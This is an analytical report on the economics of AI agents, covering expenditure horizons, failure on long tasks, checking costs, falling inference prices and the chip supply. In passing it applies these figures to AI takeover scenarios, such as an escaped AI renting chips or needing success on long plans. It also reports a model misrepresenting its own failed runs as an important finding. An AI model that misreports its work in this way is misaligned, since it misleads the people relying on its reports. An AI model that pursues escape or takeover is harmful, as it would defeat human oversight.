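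A buyer may not be able to keep getting more work from an agent at the same low average cost. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person achieves as much as an agent. The agent gives better value until spending reaches that budget, after which the person does.

METR measured agents' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. METR then ran six agents, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it put their expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, and their apparent gains were random variation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but $3,000 of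 human work would be expected to match them, with an improvement of about 1.2%.

Tokens were a small part of the cost. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of it in most runs, partly because the agents had four servers of H100s available the whole time and used them inefficiently. METR thinks a better setup would cut the cost considerably but probably wouldn't raise the maximum improvement.

Even if an agent beats a person with the first $1,000 spent on a problem, a second agent won't necessarily do the same with the next $1,000. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent can pick the low apples cheaply, but another copy of it can't reach any higher. A person is slower but can also reach some of the higher ones. If this is right, extra copies of the same model run out of useful work on a problem even when they cost almost nothing. The result comes from one optimisation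 problem and from agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much people and agents could achieve together.

### How failure raises the cost of long tasks

The cost of finished work also depends on how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a separate analysis of METR's data in 2025, Ord suggested that agents might have a constant risk of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work, however far they have got. Success then falls in the same way as a radioactive substance decays:

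Chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ time horizon)

A model with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks, so it needs an average of 2, 4 and 16 attempts per success. Each attempt at a four-hour task also costs four times as much as an attempt at a one-hour task, so each success costs 32 times as much. A person charges four times as much for the four-hour task as for the one-hour task.

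Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which allows the risk of failure to fall as the agent gets further into a task:

Chance of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

When k is 1, Hamilton's model is the same as Ord's. Hamilton's estimates of k are between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, who learn more about a task as they work on it. A lower k means a better chance of finishing very long tasks. The two models fit the available results about equally well and differ mainly on long tasks, where there are few measurements. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

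The table below shows how much this matters, using k = 0.7 and an agent that costs $4 per replaced hour for each attempt.

| Task length compared with the horizon | Success, constant risk | Cost per replaced hour | Success, falling risk | Cost per replaced hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | $8 | 50% | $8 |
| 2 times | 25% | $16 | 32% | $12 |
| 4 times | 6% | $64 | 16% | $25 |
| 8 times | 0.4% | $1,024 | 5% | $78 |
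| 16 times | 0.002% | $262,000 | 0.8% | $500 |

Against a person at $120 an hour, the agent breaks even at 30 attempts per success. That happens on tasks about 5 times its horizon if the risk of failure is constant, and almost 10 times if the risk falls. With a constant risk, making inference ten times cheaper would raise the break-even length from 5 horizons to about 8, while doubling the horizon would double it. Longer horizons therefore do more than cheaper tokens to make long tasks affordable, provided the price per attempt is already low.

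Both models assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is too optimistic when an agent keeps making the same mistake. In Kryukov and Petrov's test, Claude Fable 5.1 failed five runs, including all three runs of one task. If the failures had been random, the chance of at least one task failing all three times would have been about 1%. Although the agent's overall success rate was high, paying for more attempts at that task might never have solved it.

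Failure on long tasks would be a bigger problem for an AI planning a takeover than for an employer, since the AI may not get a second attempt. If it could complete 20-hour plans half the time, its chance of completing a 160-hour plan would be 0.4% if the risk of failure per hour stayed constant, or 5% if that risk fell as the plan went on.

### What human checking adds

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded. That cost is close to zero for some programming, where automatic tests can reject bad answers, but most other work needs a person to check it.

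Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours, which costs $4,800 at $120 an hour. An agent with a 10-hour horizon tries the same job at $4 for each hour of human work it replaces, so each attempt costs $160. If a person needs four hours to check an attempt, that adds $480, three times the cost of running the agent.

| How the employer checks each attempt | Cost per success, constant risk | Cost per success, falling risk |
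|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests at no cost | $2,600 | $1,000 |
| A person for 4 hours | $10,200 | $4,000 |
| A person for 8 hours | $17,900 | $7,000 |

With automatic tests, the agent is cheaper than the person under either model. With four hours of checking, it is cheaper only if the risk falls during the task, and with eight hours it is more expensive under both models. Free inference wouldn't change the eight-hour result, because the agent succeeds at most 16% of the time. Each success therefore takes more than six eight-hour checks on average, which is longer than doing the job by hand.

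In general, an agent can save money only if its success rate is higher than the time needed to check its work divided by the time needed to do the job. If a check takes a tenth as long as the job, the agent needs a success rate above 10%, and if it takes a third as long, the agent needs more than 33%. Better agents and quicker checks make this condition easier to meet, but cheaper chips don't.

Splitting the job can help far more than cutting the price of tokens. If the employer divides it into four 10-hour pieces and spends an hour checking each attempt, each attempt at a piece costs $40 plus $120 for the check. Each piece takes two attempts on average, so the whole job costs an average of $1,280. This excludes the cost of dividing the job and fitting the pieces together, and some jobs don't divide cleanly.

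Adding copies of an agent can make a long project more likely to fail unless their work is reliably checked between pieces. If an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, one agent has a 16% chance of completing the whole job, but four agents working in turn without checks have only a 6% chance, because each new agent starts again at the riskiest stage.

### From test tasks to real jobs

METR's cost figures come from tasks with clear goals and definite answers, and many jobs have neither. To test this difference, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

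*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A supervisor would have rejected or returned every piece of work. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

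A 65% score doesn't mean the agent has saved 65% of the labour. The models may have met the easier requirements, and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Missing the experiment's error would be serious because the report built on it could look finished. But agents can take over parts of a job well before they can do all of it. Hong and colleagues removed one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI has since partly automated that step.

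The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found a similar result with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A model with top benchmark scores can therefore still need someone to correct its work.

Epoch AI's tasks may be harder to automate than most office work. The Remote Labor Index is a broader test, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and web design, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. By the rule above, a client who gave every project to the agent first would save labour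 only if checking each result took less than 15.8% of the time needed to do the project.

Even a high score on that index wouldn't show that agents could completely replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks and judged their tasks too self-contained to show this. An employee also has to work out what needs doing, find the relevant information and deal with changes along the way. Someone has to prepare a benchmark task before the agent starts, and the agent's hourly rate excludes that cost.

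The model's price still matters for less valuable work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks already can't justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2. This can be true even if agents cost a few percent of an engineer's wage, because a task may be worth much less than an engineer's time, or a cheaper model may do it well enough. An employer comparing agents with low-paid workers also has less to save per hour, and so less to spend on retries and checks.

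### Why an AI bill can exceed a payroll

In October 2026, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was soaring. This alone doesn't show that agents are more expensive than people, because a company's total bill depends on how many agents it runs as well as on what each one costs.

An engineer who costs $120 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year costs $240,000 a year. At $13 per running hour, two agents running day and night for a year cost about $228,000. If every engineer kept two such agents busy, the company would spend almost as much on AI as on engineers, even if each finished task cost far less than before. At $45 per running hour, one agent running about 15 hours a day would cost as much as the engineer.

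Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how much usable work it produces. It would be a bargain if each pair of agents did the work of five more engineers. At the same hourly price, the company could be losing money if most of the agents' output needed correction, or if they were making improvements that nobody would have paid a person to make. To compare agents with staff, a company would need to add its whole AI bill to the cost of staff time spent on instructions, checks and repairs, then divide the total by the amount of work it accepted.

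## How fast the price of a given level of ability falls

If the first human-level system is too expensive to use widely, how long it stays that way depends on how fast its price falls. The price of a fixed level of performance falls quickly. People often confuse this with the price of using the best available model, which can rise at the same time because a new leading model may need far more computing power per task than the last one.

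In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a roughly 725-fold drop in price. Buyers who were happy with 75% got all of that saving, but those who always wanted the highest score had moved on to other models and may have paid more.

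### The price of a fixed score

These figures come from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarises a longer Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026). The longer report uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It compares models, reasoning settings and token limits to find the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates since 2023. On average, the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

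The price of a given level of ability fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. It fell much faster when models had only recently reached that level, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. The o3 example works out at about 80-fold a year, so it reflects the fast early phase rather than the average.

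Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, a study from MIT, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider charged for that model. The prices came from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted this equation to the rest:

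log(price of running the benchmark) = constant + a × logit(score) + b × time

The logit stretches differences between scores near 0% or 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient b measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
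| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | Too few models |

SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three to agent work, but its result is based on only 13 data points. A figure below 1 would mean prices rose, so the data are consistent with no fall.

The two studies' findings differ less than their headline figures. Both found that prices fell fastest in mathematics, and faster for high scores than for low ones. In the MIT data, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI's study also covers a longer period, and its search across reasoning settings probably found cheap ways to reach a score that comparing models alone would miss.

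Both studies count the cost of answering the questions, which is a better measure than the price per token. In March 2025, Epoch AI used token prices to estimate that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the estimates to reasoning models, which can have a lower price per token but cost more per answer because they generate so many tokens.

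### What ordinary buyers pay

Most buyers don't switch to the cheapest suitable model every month, and measures of the whole market show a slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with a scale of ability estimated from benchmark scores. For a given level of ability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to heavily used models and adjusts for speed and other features. It puts the fall at 71% a year, or 3.4-fold, while the average price buyers paid fell by 17%.

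In both datasets, the posted prices of existing models changed little. Most of the saving came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data.

The average price businesses pay can also fall when they change which models they buy, even if no model gets cheaper. Fortune (2026) reports data from the spending platform Ramp showing that the average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. Frontier models' share of their usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

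For takeover scenarios, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of ability matters more than the average cost. A developer whose human-level system costs too much to run has a strong incentive to find a cheaper version, and so does an escaped AI that has to rent its own chips. Their costs could fall much faster than the average customer's bill.

### The rising price of the best model

While reaching a fixed score became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year across the three benchmarks. This range is uncertain because only a handful of models set a new record on each benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how both trends can occur together. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times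 as much as before.

Higher spending on inference explains much of the progress on some tests and little on others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as the record. On software engineering and competition mathematics, the record rose only 12% to 14% faster than scores at a fixed cost. Ord's account of progress through heavier inference therefore fits GPQA Diamond better than the other two.

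Both trends could affect a human-level system. It might be very expensive at first and become cheap soon afterwards, by which time its developer would be running a better and more expensive one. A scenario that needs a huge number of human-level copies depends on the price of that fixed level of ability. But if the AI has to outmatch the people and AI systems defending against it, it may need to stay near the frontier, because the defenders' models get cheaper too.

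### Where the savings come from

To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition between providers should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of the hardware. On GPQA Diamond, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year. Over the same period, the cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 30% a year, or about 1.4-fold. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves a fall of about 3-fold a year from better algorithms.

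That figure covers every way to get the same score with less computation, including better training data, mixture-of-experts designs that use only part of a model's weights for each token, and distillation into smaller models. The study doesn't separate their contributions, so the figure doesn't show how fast prices would fall if distillation stopped working.

Better chips account for a smaller part of the fall in price. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. If Epoch AI's figure of a 13-fold annual fall in price includes all of that gain, the price would still have fallen almost 9-fold a year without it.

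Competition explains most of the rest, although its effect varies. The price of a given GPQA score fell only slightly faster for all models than for open-weight ones. In mathematics, the price of a given score fell two and a half times as fast for all models as for open-weight ones, which suggests that companies cut their profit margins or that closed models became more efficient than open ones.

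Better algorithms don't always make AI cheaper to run. A developer can use one to get the same ability for less money or more ability for the same money, and the leading companies have mostly wanted more ability.

The 3-fold figure is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

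### How long a high price would last

Suppose a system costs F times too much for a particular use, and its price falls r-fold each year. After t years the price has fallen by a factor of r^t, so the system becomes affordable when r^t equals F:

Years until affordable = ln F ÷ ln r

For a system that costs 100 times too much, ln F is 4.61. The wait is about 1.8 years if the price falls 13-fold a year (ln r = 2.56), or about 2.9 years if it falls 5-fold a year (ln r = 1.61).

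| How many times too expensive | 13-fold a year (Epoch AI) | 5-fold a year (low end of the MIT range) | 3-fold a year (better algorithms alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 | 3.6 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |

In Ord's most extreme example, a human-level system costs $10,000 an hour. Its price has to fall 83-fold to match a software engineer's rate of $120 an hour, which takes 1.7 years at Epoch AI's rate of decline and 2.7 years at the lower MIT rate. Falling to $1 an hour takes 3.6 years at Epoch AI's rate and 5.7 years at MIT's.

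The wait is not very sensitive to the starting price. If the system is twice as expensive as expected, the wait grows by about three months if prices fall 13-fold a year, and by about five months if they fall 5-fold. Even a tenfold error in forecasting the cost of the first human-level system changes the expected wait by only one or two years. The rate of decline matters more, and published estimates of that rate differ widely.

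At Epoch AI's rate, a developer with a lot of money can get the system 1.8 years early by paying 100 times the affordable price. This could be worthwhile for the few important projects that worried Ord.

The last column of the table applies to a developer with a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let it run more copies on chips it already owns, but cheaper hardware and lower profit margins don't. If its chips can run 10,000 copies now, a 3-fold yearly improvement in algorithms would let them run a million after 4.2 years, and the developer could get there sooner by adding new chips.

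The formula also assumes a constant rate, while Epoch AI's data show prices falling fast at first and then more slowly. If the rate started at 75-fold a year, slowed evenly to 4.7-fold over two years and then stayed there, a hundredfold gap would close in about 1.4 years. A thousandfold gap would take 2.7 years, the same as at a constant 13-fold a year.

### When the estimate could be wrong

Benchmark prices may be a poor guide to the price of long agent tasks. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions, puzzles and games, where answers can be scored immediately. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary expected the price of finished work, including retries and checks, to fall much more slowly. Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but this is weak evidence against Epoch AI's finding because Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set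 Epoch AI's lowest prices.

METR's records of agent runs give the formula more support. Capping the cost of each task barely slowed the growth of time horizons, so inference does seem to be getting cheaper for longer tasks too when a computer can check the result.

Human checking lengthens the wait for AI to match a person's price, because the cost of checking doesn't fall with the price of tokens. Suppose a person would charge $4,800 for a job, and an AI uses $480,000 of inference for each success. If checking is free, inference has to become 100 times cheaper to match that price, which takes 1.8 years at 13-fold a year. If checking costs $2,400 per finished job, only $2,400 is left for inference, so inference has to become 200 times cheaper, which takes 2.1 years. If checking costs $4,320, the wait is 2.7 years.

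A small model may also match a large one's score without matching its ability, because companies may have trained newer models on text that includes the test questions. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks behind the ability scale and found patterns consistent with this in six. Removing those six barely changed the models' ranking, but under two of Zhu's three methods it roughly halved the part of the price fall that came from rising ability. A cheap imitation of a human-level system might therefore do well on tests but fail at the long, unfamiliar work that a takeover would involve.

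Prices also differ from costs. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that AI companies lose money, so part of the fall may come from investors subsidizing customers' use. Some low prices are also temporary. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026, once people had adopted them. But if a company charges a premium for a new system, the system costs its developer less than the market price suggests. For a developer deciding how many copies to run, open-weight prices are probably the better guide. At their rate of decline, 4.6-fold a year, a hundredfold gap takes three years to close.

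Finally, the trend could stop. Roodman and Bye cite rougher evidence that the fall has continued at about the same pace since late 2021, but Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. If the price of human-level work fell only at the 1.7-fold yearly rate that Zhu found over the whole period, closing a hundredfold gap would take nine years. As of September 2026, the cheapest models were still improving much faster than the market as a whole, and the price would fall that slowly only if this stopped.

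## How many agents the world's chips can run, and who gets to use them

Models that need less compute let each chip do more work, but the number of agents also depends on how many chips exist and what else people want to use them for. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many workers' worth of AI labour OpenAI's chips could supply. In October 2026, it estimated how many agents could run on all the AI chips shipped worldwide from 2025 through 2027.

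### The workforce on OpenAI's chips

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI could generate in a day. Press reports suggested that the company had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models for its users. At 5% to 30% of their rated speed, those chips would perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could generate roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

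An estimate based on usage fell in the lower part of that range. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. If each took 4,000 tokens and customers' own software added another 25%, OpenAI was generating 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined both approaches and got a median of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of about 80 million people if a GPT-5 token achieved as much as a token of human thought, but on METR's software tasks it achieved less. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. A full day's work would therefore take 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

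Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of that spread comes from the ratio of AI tokens to human tokens needed for the same work, which depends on the task. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use thinking about it, but on METR's tasks it may need more than 30 times as many as a person would.

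Seven million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. It is also about 700 times the number of people at the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000. The world's working population is still more than a hundred times larger.

An older method estimates the number of agents by dividing a company's computing power by the brain's. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate, one brain performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so 10^25 FLOP would run about 116,000 brains for a day. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but Epoch AI's median of 7 million is only 70 times larger. The real gap is smaller still, because the brain-based figure counts copies that run around the clock, while Epoch AI's counts eight-hour days. In eight-hour days, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers,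 a twentieth of Epoch AI's median.

The remaining difference comes from how little computation GPT-5 uses. To keep pace with one person on METR's tasks, it needs between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 6 to 360 times less than the brain estimate. Counting tokens is therefore the better method for existing models, but it is less reliable for a system that can do everything a person can, because such a system might need far more computation than GPT-5. If it needed as much as the brain estimate, OpenAI's chips in 2025 could have run enough copies for a very large research staff, but not nearly enough for a rival population.

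### From memory shipments to agents

Li and Bye start with the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. They project HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 and calculate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips that memory could equip. They then multiply that number by how many agents each chip can run at once.

The last step depends on the model. Li and Bye estimate about 1.9 billion concurrent agents for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, using public measurements of how many sessions a chip can serve. For frontier models, Epoch AI estimates 33 million to 171 million. That calculation also uses the cost of an agent-hour, presumably because the developers of closed models don't publish how much hardware each session occupies. Stewart treats the 1.9 billion figure as an upper bound because it assumes that agents run on cheap models.

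An agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so 33 million to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million employees. By comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. The 4.2 multiplier assumes that each agent always has another task ready. An agent that finishes at midnight and waits until morning for someone to approve its work loses most of this advantage.

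As a rough check, Epoch AI's earlier model of inference capacity implies that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could together produce about 6 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025 if each request carried 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents. That is enough for 170 million simultaneous sessions at 35 tokens per second each, about the slowest speed that users find acceptable. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, it will reach about 2 billion sessions by the end of 2027, almost the same as Li and Bye's figure for DeepSeek. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, the 2027 total is only 165 million.

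The close agreement is partly luck. The earlier model covers only about 40% of the world's computing power and assumes a different open-weight model and chips that reprocess all the input each time. But it shows that longer working contexts can cut the number of agents as much as switching from a cheap model to a frontier one.

The 2025 and 2026 estimates agree less well. The 2025 estimate, based on Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, implies about 15 workers for each H100-equivalent used for inference. At recent growth rates, manufacturers will ship about 130 million H100-equivalents from 2025 through 2027. Li and Bye's frontier agents, divided among those chips, supply the hours of only one to six full-time employees per H100-equivalent. Their figures are lower partly because they count hours and give no credit for working faster than a person, and partly because long agent sessions fill up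 memory, while the 2025 estimate starts from all of OpenAI's tokens, including those in short chats. The lower figures are probably more accurate for agents doing long projects.

Both estimates describe what the hardware could do. Li and Bye's total also requires every chip shipped in three years to run agents, with none left for training. They note that delays in building data centres could postpone the chips' use.

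### Why demand could outgrow the supply

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Growth has slowed since the 2023 surge. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures count sales, so they include chips not yet installed. Capacity for running agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold in the most recent year that Li measured, because newer systems improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic.

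Demand seems to be growing even faster. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned of a compute crunch, in which customers want more tokens at current prices than the world's chips can produce. Google's token volume had been growing about tenfold a year, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated similar growth across all providers.

Software engineers alone could use much of the supply. At 128,000 tokens of input per request, the Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's model could supply 500 million tokens per second. Epoch AI assumed that there are 30 million software engineers worldwide and that 47% use AI every day. If each daily user used as much as the average Meta employee, about 1 million output tokens a day, they would need roughly 200 million tokens per second. Apple reportedly allows some engineers to spend up to $300 a day. If every daily user spent that much on an open-weight model, they would need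 about 4 billion tokens per second.

The $300 is an allowance at one rich company, so the lower figure is more realistic for 2026. But if demand starts at 200 million tokens per second and grows tenfold a year, while supply starts at 500 million and grows 3.4-fold a year, demand catches up in about ten months, or about 14 months if supply grows 4.6-fold a year.

Token counts can exaggerate this growth. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, while people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens came from rereading earlier text. Because that text is cached, rereading it takes little new arithmetic, though it still takes up scarce memory.

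Output tokens are better evidence because the model has to generate each one. According to vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for serving models, OpenAI reported in June that its coding agent Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens across Codex and ChatGPT. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that serve models. Agents are therefore already a main use of inference chips, and any new population of agents would compete with them for the same memory.

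When computing power is short, the price of large models rises and some users move to smaller ones. Epoch AI doesn't expect this to leave ordinary users worse off for long, because small models improve quickly enough to match today's best. There were signs of a shortage by spring 2026. Hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, and Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at busy times. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as exceeding supply in November.

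The first human-level system would probably be a large model with long contexts, the kind that a chip shortage makes most expensive to run. Its developer could still run it, but each copy would use chips that paying customers also wanted.

### How much of the world's computing power the leading developers use

The companies most likely to build such a system use a minority of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million, or 20% to 30% of the operating total, depending mainly on how long installation takes.

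Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The last column shows each median divided by 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Share of operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
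| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Some of the remaining chips run the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks, while others generate images and video, support research in biology and robotics, or run smaller developers' models.

A developer with a breakthrough could therefore expand quickly if other users gave up their chips, but only until it had the world's whole supply. If OpenAI had rented every operating chip in the world at the end of 2025, it would have had about nine times as many as it was already using. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate implies that each H100-equivalent can do the work of 15 people on tasks that GPT-5 could do, so the world's 16 million H100-equivalents could do the work of about 230 million people on those tasks. To get all those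 chips, a company would have to persuade or force everyone else to stop using AI.

Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also own few of the chips they use and mostly rent from cloud companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (Epoch AI, 2026). By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

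Owners will rent even to competitors if the price is high enough. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. The deal supports the argument that a developer with a valuable enough model could outbid other users, but also shows how expensive a sudden expansion can be.

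The room for such deals is shrinking. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as factories produce new chips. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

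The date of a breakthrough therefore affects how the number of copies grows. After a breakthrough in 2027, a developer could still add copies by taking over chips from other users. By 2030, the developer might already control most of the world's chips, so it could run far more copies on the first day but would have less room to add more.

### Customers, training and experiments

To give all its chips to new agents, a developer would have to take them from customers, which would reduce revenue, and from research, which would delay its next model. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research, including training. In 2024, research took the larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

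Even a small share of an AI company's computing power can support a large workforce of agents. In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 6% was about 105,000 H100-equivalents. If each did the work of 15 people, together they would do the work of about 1.5 million, but only on tasks that GPT-5 could do. If human-level research took 100 times as many tokens, the same chips would do the work of about 15,000 people, which is still more than the combined staff of the leading developers.

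Competition for chips therefore restricts some plans much more than others. A company can reassign 6% of its chips without upsetting many customers. To staff a large part of the economy with agents, companies would need most of the world's chips and would have to earn enough from the agents to keep paying for those chips.

### Who pays for the agents

Li and Bye calculate that selling only a fifth of the projected capacity at current prices would earn companies $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The other four-fifths could go to training, research and free users. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. At current prices, that would pay for only 4% to 8% of the capacity.

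The gap between potential and forecast revenue could close if customers started buying agents even faster than they do now, or if prices fell. A reader of Li and Bye's summary pointed out that using current prices is a big assumption, because the price of a given level of ability halves about every quarter. If the price of an hour of agent time fell by 80%, a fifth of the capacity would bring in $0.5 trillion to $1.1 trillion, close to the revenue forecast. But the chips would cost as much as before, so their owners would have less money to repay their debts.

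Li and Bye therefore warn of a possible glut of agents, less than five months after Epoch AI warned of a shortage of compute. The two warnings are compatible, because demand for tokens could exceed what today's chips can supply but fall short of what the much larger stock due by the end of 2027 could supply. The best models could also be scarce while cheap ones are in surplus.

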